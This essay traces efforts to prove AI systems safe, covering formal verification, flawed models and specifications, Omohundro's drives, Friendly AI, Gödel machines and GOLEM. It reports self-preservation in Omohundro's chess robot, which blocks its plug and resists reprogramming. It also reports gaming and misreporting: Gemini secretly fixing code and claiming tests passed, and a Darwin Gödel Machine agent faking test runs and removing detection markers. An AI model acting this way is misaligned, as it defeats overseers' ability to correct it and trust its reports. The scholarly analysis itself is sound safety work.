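# Hopes for provable safety in AI alignment before 2023

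## What a safety proof shows and what it assumes

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may one day outperform the people in charge of them. From the 1990s to 2022, several groups of researchers hoped to solve at least part of this problem by proving, before anyone switched a system on, that it would stay within certain bounds. They planned to use formal verification, a method chip designers routinely use to prove mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement, usually with a computer checking the steps.

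A safety proof is attractive because it covers every run that the model allows, even if there are infinitely many, while a test covers only the cases that somebody ran. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a later defence of the idea, notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

### Model, specification, deduction

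A safety proof has three parts. The *system model* is a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. The *specification* is an exact mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The *deduction* is the chain of logical steps showing that anything that behaves as the model describes will meet the specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) splits the system model into one description of the machine and another of its environment. A verification program takes both descriptions and the specification, and outputs yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run that breaks the specification.

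Suppose a robot drives along a track of five squares, and square five is the top of a staircase. Once a second, its controller reads the current square and gives a command, which is "right" in squares one to three and "left" in square four.

- **System model:** the robot starts in square one, its sensor always reports the correct square, and each command moves it exactly one square in the direction given.
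- **Specification:** the robot is never in square five.
- **Deduction:** the robot starts somewhere in squares one to four. If it is in one, two or three now, it will be in two, three or four a second later; if it is in four, it will be in three. So a robot within squares one to four stays within them at the next step, and therefore at every step after that.

The argument takes three sentences and covers all future time, which no amount of watching the robot could do.

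### When the model is wrong

Now somebody mops the floor. When the robot receives the command "right" in square three, its wheels slip and it slides two squares instead of one, down the stairs. The proof is still correct, but it assumed that the robot moves exactly one square at a time, which is false on a wet floor.

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals had reflected off the rising moon, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof would probably not have helped, because the same designers would have left the moon out of the model. For Wi-Fi, cryptographers had separately proved the security of the handshake that sets up a connection and of the encryption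 that follows. Nobody had proved the combination secure, and in 2017 the KRACK attacks broke it. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, contains the first model detailed enough to detect those attacks.

In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee (2015) generalises the point as the "Kopetz principle", after the engineer Hermann Kopetz. The principle is that a definitive statement about a system, including that it is safe, is arguably always a statement about a model of the system.

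One remedy is to make the model more permissive by letting each command move the robot one *or* two squares, without specifying which. The old controller now fails verification, with the counterexample one, three, five. A more cautious controller passes. It commands "right" in squares one and two and "left" in three and four. From one or two the robot can get no further than four, and from three or four it can only go back. The new proof holds on both wet and dry floors, but the robot now reaches square four only if it slides there from square two. The proof still does not cover a slide of three squares.

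Another remedy is to check the model while the machine runs. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that only measurements can show whether a model faithfully represents the motors and the environment. Its method derives a monitor from the proof to compare the measurements with the model. If the controller issues a bad command, a fallback can replace it before it reaches the motors. A slide is harder to handle because the sensors register it only after it has begun.

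Researchers can also measure how far a good model differs from real driving. Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reports an experiment in which a self-driving car turned right while a pedestrian crossed. The team ran 1,294 simulations, picked seven cases and repeated them on a test track. Cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track 93.5% of the time, while cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe on the track 62.5% of the time. Such simulations are useful for finding faults, but a proof that the simulated car is safe would not guarantee that the real car is safe.

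### When the specification is wrong

The model is exact when the floor is dry, but the specification mentions only square five. If a toddler is sitting in square two, the robot drives into that square on its first move without violating the specification.

In Smith's arithmetical example, a programmer wants to split a number C into two factors and specifies that the program must return A and B such that A × B = C. The program is proved to meet this specification, but given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, −1 and −14 still satisfy the specification. Smith argues that a so-called proof of correctness establishes only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are consistent with each other. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Nancy Leveson, an authority on software safety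 quoted by the blogger egdaylight, believes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

Even collision avoidance is hard to specify. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved several safety properties for a broad class of controllers. When obstacles are stationary, the robot must never hit one. When obstacles move, no controller can guarantee this, because somebody may drive into a parked robot. They therefore proved "passive safety", which means that any collision happens while the robot is standing still. But a robot can meet that requirement by stopping right in front of a vehicle that has no time to brake. "Passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others room to avoid it. To prove this, the team had to assume that the others had a minimum braking power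 and a maximum reaction time. The better specification thus needed a more detailed model, with more assumptions that could be false. They write that the guarantee holds "as long as the robot fits to the model".

They also proved that the robot could still get somewhere. This matters because a robot that never moves obeys almost any list of prohibitions. On the track, forbidding both square two and square five leaves the robot stuck in square one.

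### Agents, utility functions and reinforcement learning

Most attempts to prove AI safe concern *agents*. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule for choosing actions based on those observations. The track robot is a simple agent whose designer wrote the whole policy in two lines. Alignment researchers worried about agents that would work out their own actions in surroundings nobody had listed in advance. A proof could not go through such an agent's policy line by line, so it had to start from something more general, such as what the agent was trying to achieve.

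The usual way to write that down is a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number. The agent tries to maximize its expected value, the average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose reaching square four is worth 10, falling down the stairs −100 and staying put 0. If a move from square three ends in a fall with probability q, moving is worth 10(1 − q) − 100q on average. This is above zero whenever q is below one in eleven, so an agent facing a 5% risk of falling will move. A specification that forbids square five would rule this out. The difference between weighing a harm and forbidding it comes up repeatedly in attempts at provable safety.

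*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The designer writes the reward, and the learning process produces the policy. A robot that learns this way starts with more or less random moves and, in the simplest case, learns to avoid stairs only after falling down them. This makes a safety proof difficult for two reasons. First, Seshia and colleagues note that in traditional verification the system is known precisely, as a program or a circuit, whereas a learning system changes as it meets new data. Second, the reward is itself a kind of specification and, like other specifications, can fail to capture what its designer intends. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that an agent that learns from human feedback may score highest by taking control of the reward mechanism instead of doing what people want.

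### Four meanings of "provable"

People have used the word "provable" for at least four rather different achievements.

The most concrete example is a program checked by machine. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices), always follows its specification, and a computer checked every step of the proof. They assumed that the hardware, the hand-written assembly code and the compiler, which translates the source code for the machine, were correct. Later work removed the need to assume this of the compiler for some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM chips and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works correctly. The project considers such a list a strength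 because a few explicit assumptions are far easier to check than many thousands of lines of code. It also concedes that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and make the kernel behave differently from what the proof predicts.

A recent trial supports this fairly well. AI agents had written a data-compression program and a proof, in the proof language Lean, that decompressing a compressed file of under a gigabyte gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked the program in April 2026 with 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, partly because Lean prevents many such errors by design. It found two bugs elsewhere, one in a file-reading module about which nobody had proved anything and the other in the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. The deduction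 itself can also fail. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get the proof checker to accept any theorem, including false ones (Lean, 2026). Such flaws matter more when the author of the proof is an AI system under pressure to produce one. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay from January 2026, describes a simpler trick by an early version of Gemini, Google's language model. Given a deliberately faulty sorting program to test, Gemini quietly corrected the program and then reported that the tests had passed.

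A **theorem about an idealised agent** describes a mathematical model rather than a program that can be checked. The best-known such agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner that considers every computable environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine can run it. Theorems of this kind can still be informative. If an agent with unlimited computing power and a given utility function would resist being switched off, the fault lies in the goal, and faster hardware won't fix it. A theorem showing that the ideal agent is safe is less useful, because a real system can only approximate that agent and the theorem may not hold for the approximation.

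Another kind of guarantee is a **bound that holds with high probability**. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple one. Suppose a proof shows that a system meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the real system should meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the floor makes the track robot slip once in a thousand moves, the guarantee is about 90% for a hundred moves and about 37% for a thousand. Someone also has to estimate ε. A million miles of driving without an accident suggests a low failure rate, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts both outright guarantees and guaranteed probabilities as "guaranteed safety by design".

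The weakest kind of guarantee is a **result that holds only in the limit**. A theorem might establish that the share of time a robot spends in square five shrinks towards zero as it keeps learning. The robot could still fall ten million times first. Unless the theorem also gives a rate, it guarantees nothing about any particular day. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10, and put those that would cover every case only if they ran for ever at level 6. They reserve the term "strong guarantees" for level 8 and above, where one knows how much remains unchecked after a finite time. These kinds can also combine, since many theorems about idealised agents hold only in the limit.

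### The attempts, 1994–2022

In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed building a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics into planning software. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky published his first long work on "Friendly AI" in 2001, and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the self-rewriting Gödel machine in 2003. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published work on the Löbian obstacle, a limit on how far a proof system can trust itself. It published work on shutdown and "corrigibility" in 2015 and on logical induction in 2016. Also in 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong published their work on safely interruptible agents, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry published the first version of their programme for verified AI. Reluplex, a tool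 for verifying neural networks, appeared in 2017, and Russell's book *Human Compatible* appeared in 2019. Michael Cohen, Hutter and colleagues published theorems about cautious learners from 2019 onwards, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry published a revised version of their programme in 2022.

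## Early plans for AI systems built under proven constraints

In the early 1990s, many AI programs that chose their own actions were planners. A planner starts with a description of the world, a goal and a list of possible actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Its designer can read all these inputs, so planners were well suited to trying out safety constraints.

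### The First Law in a planning program

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software robot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids robots to harm people, but "harm" is too vague for a program, so Weld and Etzioni replaced it with two constraints whose details the user specifies.

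- **Dont-disturb:** no action in the plan may make a condition false if it was true at the start. The condition might be that each file either still exists or has a copy on tape.
- **Restore:** the agent may break the condition while it works but should repair it by the end, for instance by recompressing files that it had to open.

A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's order, and the order overrides a restore constraint. If the robot can free disk space only by destroying files that have no backup, it must refuse.

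Before adding an action to the plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. Suppose the action is deleting a paper that has no copy on tape. The planner can avoid some harms by preventing the circumstances in which an action causes them, but deletion always removes the file. So the planner must either copy the paper to tape first or drop the action. The check is quick because the constraints are written in a very simple language. Weld and Etzioni also considered having the agent prove in a general logic of time that each action was harmless, but rejected this as computationally intractable.

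The guarantee assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has exactly the predicted effect. If a colleague wipes the tape an hour later, the paper on it is lost, even though the plan satisfied its constraint. The user also has to think of each harm in advance. Asimov's law forbids harm through inaction too, but Weld and Etzioni were doubtful about this part because an agent that took it seriously might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working.

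### Learning without breaking the proof

Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory asked how an agent could learn and still keep a verified property. Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) uses the example of a lander and two rovers on another planet. The first rover collects samples and passes them to the second, which takes them to the lander. The lander sends data to Earth. Each machine's plan is a finite-state automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. A model checker, a program that searches every state the machines can reach, confirmed that under the combined plan the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting, and that whenever the first rover delivers, the lander eventually goes into receiving mode.

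If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander adapts by deleting "transmit" from one state of its plan, it does not need to verify the plan again. A plan has a property only if every sequence of actions it allows has that property. Deleting an action removes some sequences and adds none, so whatever was true of all the sequences is still true of those that remain.

Other changes allow new sequences, and Gordon gives counterexamples in which such changes break a property. For these cases, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only part of the plan. In tests, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than verifying from scratch.

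This does address the problem that a learning system changes after the proof, but only for small systems. The machines learn one step at a time from a fixed list of operations, and the time needed to check a joint plan grows exponentially with the number of machines. The two properties also concern only the order of actions, so a rover could satisfy both and still drive into a crater.

### Omohundro's chess robot

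In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system would develop certain "drives", whatever its goal. His example was a robot whose only goal was to win at chess.

Suppose a chess-playing robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but sees a 10% chance that somebody will unplug it before the first one. Blocking access to the plug would take the time of five games. The robot expects 900 wins if it does nothing and 995 if it blocks the plug, so it blocks the plug, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. By similar reasoning, it resists being reprogrammed to play checkers as well as chess, since it would then play less chess, and it seeks more computing power because that improves its play.

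Real systems do not calculate with perfect consistency, but Omohundro argued that inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. A system that can rewrite itself therefore has a reason to find and remove such faults. He also allowed for exceptions. For example, a system might add a taste for revenge to its own goals because a credible threat of retaliation can deter attackers.

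In slides from 2011, Omohundro presented four of these claims as theorems: rational systems won't change their utility functions, will resist attempts to change them, will resist shutdown and will seek more resources. He listed assumptions but gave no proofs. One assumption is that the agent's mind is outside its environment, which is questionable for a robot whose processor stops when the robot is unplugged. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical". Other researchers later proved theorems about shutdown and power in precisely defined models.

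### Five properties to prove

Omohundro concluded that powerful systems needed proven limits. The same slides list five properties:

- The program runs only on specified hardware.
- It uses only specified resources.
- It reliably shuts down in specified conditions.
- It limits self-improvement to specified types.
- Any computation it starts also respects these limits.

The last property closes a loophole Omohundro described in the 2008 talk, in which a system that may not rewrite itself builds a "proxy" to do the forbidden work. He called it "a hopeless task" to keep such systems from improving themselves, because they would treat every barrier as a problem to solve. Three years later, he hoped a proof could rule out every way around the barriers.

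None of the five properties refers to people or harm. This makes them much easier to specify, because processors, memory and shutdown conditions can all be represented in a mathematical model of a computer. It also means they leave out most of what could go wrong. For example, a program that satisfies all five can still give its operators disastrous advice.

### One step of the scaffold

Omohundro expected that people would need the help of AI to design safe AI. He compared the solution to building a stone arch, which builders support with a wooden form because it is unstable until it is complete. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) proposes a series of provably safe systems, each of which helps to build a more powerful and less restricted successor. The journal article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) presents the same strategy. The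 step from the first system to the second (S₁ and S₂ in the 2011 slides) would go roughly as follows.

1. People write a formal model of an ordinary present-day computer, including its machine language and operating system. They prove that S₁, running on this model, has the five properties.
2. S₁ designs a new computer that is easier to model accurately, and a program, S₂, to run on it.
3. S₁ constructs a proof that S₂, running on the model of the *new* computer, meets its own specification.
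4. A proof checker goes through the proof line by line.
5. People build the new computer and start S₂, which begins work on S₃.

Step 4 makes the plan more plausible because people do not have to trust S₁ or understand how it found the proof. A sound checker rejects any proof with a faulty step. People do have to trust the checker, but Omohundro pointed out that proof checkers are short enough for people to examine directly.

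The proof must also cover the code that the machine runs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly added a back door to Unix and copied this behavior into new versions of itself. Neither program's source code showed any sign of the back door, so a correct proof about the source code would have missed it.

People still have to check the model of the new computer and the specification of S₂ themselves. If S₁ also drafts these, its mistakes in them could go undetected.

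### Where the plan is weak

Omohundro knew about the first difficulty. He wrote in the 2011 slides that "Proofs are only as good as the accuracy of the model" and that nobody had designed existing hardware to be modelled accurately. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), he was fairly confident about systems that only compute. For systems that act in the physical world, he thought the best one could hope for was a strict limit on the probability of harm. Engineers can lower that probability with redundancy. For example, the Univac I, an early computer built from unreliable vacuum tubes, did every calculation twice and compared the results.

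An intelligent system makes this harder. A robot meets a wet floor its designers forgot about only by chance, but a system trying to escape its constraints will look for situations in which the model is wrong. Omohundro cites an attack in which one virtual machine stole a secret key from another, supposedly separate one on the same computer by observing their shared cache. A hostile system might also push its hardware into unusual conditions, where the measured failure rates no longer apply.

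His remedy was both to prove the constraints and to choose a utility function that makes the system "want" to obey them, because he thought neither was enough alone. A willing system might fail to find an action that obeys the constraint, or might interpret the constraint differently from its designers. But this remedy brings back the problem of giving an AI the right goals, which the five properties had seemed to postpone. The goal of staying on one computer is, however, far easier to define than the goal of doing what is good for humanity.

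The plan's largest gap concerns human values. Omohundro wanted the early systems to model these values so that later systems could act on them. Yet in *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), he objected to teaching an AI morality by reinforcement learning, because it is hard to see how anyone could be convinced that the result was safe. The same objection applies to an account of human values written by S₁. A checker could confirm that S₂ follows the account, but people would have to judge whether the account is right. In the same essay, Omohundro deferred specifications for systems that act in the world to "a later time".

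Even a perfect proof about S₁ would not protect anyone from an AI that somebody else builds. Omohundro thought harmful systems would be easier to make than safe ones, since a small change to a utility function could be enough. Without safety limits, they could also use their resources more efficiently. He wanted to detect such systems before anyone deployed them, and wrote that this "suggests the need for pervasive surveillance", balanced against freedom. Intelligent monitors might report only precisely specified kinds of dangerous behaviour and provably keep everything else private. The plan would therefore require monitoring other people's computers as well as confining one program to one computer, and the monitoring would need an exact definition of "dangerous". Omohundro returned to provable safety in *Provably safe systems* (2023).

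### Yampolskiy's challenge and his doubts

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted researchers to spend less time on which ethical theory to give machines and more on engineering. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2011), he challenged them to build systems that could prove their own safety even while repeatedly improving themselves. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he and Fox made the challenge more precise by saying that safety mechanisms should still work after thousands of generations without human help. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof, which outsiders could check, that it and any upgrade were safe.

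They did not think behavioural rules could achieve this, because a superintelligent agent could probably get around any rule. The agent would need safe goals from the beginning. The drive to preserve goals that Omohundro described, which was dangerous in the chess robot, would then be useful, because the AI would protect its good goals.

Yampolskiy and Fox did not expect confinement to hold a superintelligence, but they discussed it as a stopgap, with the confined AI being asked only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, could ask the AI which to try first. The AI's answer would need to contain very little information, and a bad answer would waste three years.

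They were also unsure whether their main challenge could be solved. Errors multiply as designs become more complex, and a single bug could void the guarantee. The Löbian obstacle might even prevent an AI from proving its successor safe.

Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) raises the more general doubt that a proof is only as trustworthy as whoever or whatever checked it. A second checker can check the first, but the second then needs checking too, and the last one is usually a fallible human. More checking reduces the chance of error but cannot eliminate it.

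A proof checker may contain errors, and so may any checker used to verify it, so some doubt always remains. The same is true of the proof of Pythagoras' theorem. With a small checker that many people have examined, this doubt is probably much smaller than the doubt about the hardware model or the specification. By the time of *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy had concluded that the best anyone could hope for was "safer AI", and that this was not enough when humanity's survival was at stake. The regress of checkers does not support so strong a conclusion, because it shows only that the risk is above zero, and whether a risk is acceptable depends on its size.

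### What Rice's theorem rules out

Yampolskiy also lists Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, among the obstacles to verification. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checking program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

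Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for the property "this program never sends the command *launch*". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and sends *launch* only if P finishes. We could then use the checker on the new program to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

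Nobody can build a universal safety inspector for arbitrary software, but engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a short proof shows that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never send *launch*. Designers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to analyse. Gordon's plans had finitely many states, so the search through them always ended. Alternatively, the designer can supply a proof along with the program. Finding a proof may be impossible, but checking one is mechanical and always ends. An inspector can then reject every program that arrives without a valid proof, including the one built from P.

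The theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and one could in principle list all their possible states. Doing so is impractical, since even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends Rice's argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No general procedure can decide whether a safety property will survive the rewriting, and the same limit applies to a second general AI appointed to supervise the first. As with Rice's theorem, this does not rule out proofs in restricted cases. For example, Gordon's lander rewrote its own plan by deleting an action, and its properties were certain to survive.

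S₁ could likewise accept only successors it can prove safe. It would then have to reject some safe designs because it could not prove them safe, and a competitor without this rule could build them.

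## Friendly AI: proving that an AI keeps its goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined "Friendly AI" as AI that acts in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. He thought AI systems might quickly improve themselves far beyond the human level, so he ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. The AI would need good goals and would have to keep them while repeatedly rewriting its own program.

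### Why small errors add up

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) gives a reason to expect an AI to protect its goals without being forced to. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knows would make him want to kill. An AI that judges each modification by its current goals should likewise reject those that would change them. But this works only if the AI correctly predicts what a modification will do.

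The danger is therefore that an AI corrupts its goals by mistake, and a self-improving AI has many chances to do so. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention an AI that must make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic one. If each change has an independent chance p of corrupting the goals, the goals survive n changes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the goals survive a million changes with a probability of about 37%.

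| Number of changes | Total risk at 1 in a million per change | Total risk at 1 in a billion per change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 63% |

Such a mistake would also be unlikely to correct itself. An AI with corrupted goals would have a reason to protect those goals, as Omohundro's chess robot does and as Gandhi would if he had already taken the pill.

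The total risk stays small only if the risk per change falls fast enough. If the first change has a risk of one in a million and each later change has half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches two in a million, however many changes follow. A cleverer AI might well check its work better, but it would also have more complicated programs to check, so nobody can assume the risk would fall fast enough.

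### The comparison with chips

Yudkowsky took chip design as his model for avoiding this build-up. Manufacturers cannot replace faulty transistors in processors they have already sold, so engineers formally verify parts of the design beforehand. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, quotes a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky described the method in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but a computer can verify the proof if people choose the intermediate results to aim for. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI with at least the deductive ability of a human mathematician could do the same for its own rewrites.

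The attraction of proof is that, as Yudkowsky wrote, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the axioms are consistent. Someone who tests a million changes to an AI has a million separate chances to overlook something. With proofs, the remaining doubts are about things all the changes share, such as the axioms, the specification and the proof checker. If there is a 1% chance that any of these is flawed, the total risk from this source is at most 1%, however many changes the AI makes, because the changes can only run into a flaw that exists.

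Consistent axioms can still be false. For example, an axiom stating that memory never loses a bit creates no contradiction, but cosmic rays flip bits. Such physical faults occur independently, so their cumulative risk grows with time. Yudkowsky and colleagues call a chip an "almost perfectly deterministic environment", but even rare faults could matter over a billion changes. Engineers would have to reduce that risk with redundant hardware, because a proof about the program cannot reduce it.

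### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) had already described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, for instance a reinforcement learning program, and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, the costs of computing, the rewards and whatever its designers know about the environment. Its utility is typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. It then works as follows:

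1. The proof searcher tries out small programs that propose a rewrite and write a proof about it. They can extend the proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so no invalid step can get in.
2. The searcher looks for a proof of one particular statement, that making this rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

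If the machine leaves its program as it is, it continues the search and may find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove his main theorem, that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. He illustrates this with an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than going hungry.

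The machine has to ignore every improvement, however good, whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber notes that because real hardware makes errors, a realistic version could prove only that statements hold with some probability.

Yudkowsky and colleagues cited Gödel machines as toy examples of self-modifying systems with stable goals. But the theorem does not guarantee that the goals are good. A Gödel machine rewarded for stealing passwords would become provably better at stealing them. A Gödel machine may even replace its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard. It also runs into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to prove things about future versions of itself that will rely on their own proofs.

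### Tests in place of proofs

Two decades later, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the self-rewriting in *Darwin Gödel Machine* but dropped the proofs, because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages,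 the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score. The archive had kept the weaker versions, so later agents could build on them. A variant that kept only its latest working version performed worse.

The language model sometimes wrote that it had run software tests when it had run none. In a separate run, the researchers scored agents on how well they prevented this, using special markers in the logs to detect false reports. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications because it had removed the markers, against instructions, so the detector found nothing. Zhang and colleagues warn that if tests miss something people care about, self-improvement could amplify the problem over generations.

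A proof might not have prevented this. If the specification had been "the detector finds no false reports", the agent that removed the markers would provably have satisfied it. A correct specification would have had to define what counts as running a test.

Later systems also do without proofs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive whole lineages of agents are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

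### What was to be proved

According to Yudkowsky, the proof for a "provably Friendly" AI would concern only what happens inside the computer, so it would not show that the AI does good. It would show that the AI tries to achieve a particular goal as well as it can, given its beliefs, and that it will "preserve this entire property (including this clause)" when modifying itself. Yudkowsky posted this explanation to correct a description of the idea that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who worked with the Singularity Institute, had published on his blog in March 2010. *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (Goertzel, 2010) quotes the correction.

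Each part of this statement limits or extends what the proof would cover:

- The AI only has to *try*. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody could have proved from its program that it would win, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.
- It acts *given its beliefs*. An AI that mistakes a poison for a medicine can give it to a patient and still satisfy the statement.
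- It preserves the property *including this clause*. Otherwise the AI might build a successor with the right goals that was free to build a third system with different ones. If every version must pass on the whole property, it reaches every later version, by the same kind of step-by-step argument as in the track robot's proof.

Goertzel called an AI with this property "internally" Friendly, as opposed to "physically" Friendly, and thought the connection between the two was unclear. In his extreme example, a race of aliens destroys any planet whose inhabitants create a being with an IQ above 1,000, so building even a perfectly well-meaning AI would be fatal. A proof could assume that no such aliens exist, but any proof about the physical world would also depend on current science. Goertzel pointed out that in the 1800s, someone could have "proved" nuclear weapons impossible from the laws of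 physics as then understood.

He is right about the gap, but there is still a good reason to start with the goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that an AI whose tactic fails can update its beliefs and try again, while an AI whose goals have changed would have no reason to change them back. This argument is weaker for mistakes that leave no second chance. A well-meaning AI that releases a dangerous organism because of a false belief may correct that belief too late.

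### Goertzel's fixed goal evaluator

Goertzel thought that goals would be much easier to preserve if the AI could not rewrite every part of itself, so his design, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture), keeps a few parts fixed. He first named the design after a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of its original goals.

In GOLEM, one program controls the AI's actions while another searches for a better replacement. A predictor estimates what each candidate would do to the world, and a separate goal evaluator scores the result. A fixed program then installs the candidate with the highest expected score. The AI can also replace its search program and predictor, but a fixed tester first checks how well a new predictor would have forecast past events.

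Suppose GOLEM runs a hospital pharmacy. One candidate program would shorten queues by skipping allergy checks. If the predictor predicts the allergic reactions, the evaluator gives the candidate a low score. Another candidate would alter the evaluator so that it always gives full marks. The present evaluator scores this candidate by the present goal, so the full marks that the altered evaluator would give do not raise the candidate's score.

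Goertzel conjectured that one could prove that such a system keeps its architecture while pursuing its goal, if the evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He began a proof but did not include one in the post. Four years later, *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) offered what its abstract calls "an informal but careful argument".

In the conjecture, keeping the architecture intact is one of the AI's subgoals. If the evaluator only adds points for this, a rewrite with large enough benefits could still score higher. The architecture would have to be impossible to alter, or keeping it would have to be worth more than anything the AI could gain by altering it. The predictor could also fail, because a good record on past events doesn't guarantee good forecasts about a radically new program. A GOLEM theorem would therefore have the same limitation as Yudkowsky's statement, because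 the AI would pursue its goal based on beliefs that could be wrong.

The researcher Abram Demski asked whether the evaluator could be a simple program, since it has to judge possible futures. Goertzel replied that it would basically be "a giant simulation engine" with no goals of its own. But someone or something would have to improve it, and if a second AI did so, that AI would need an evaluator too. Goertzel followed Demski's suggestion and let the searcher learn faster approximations of the original evaluator.

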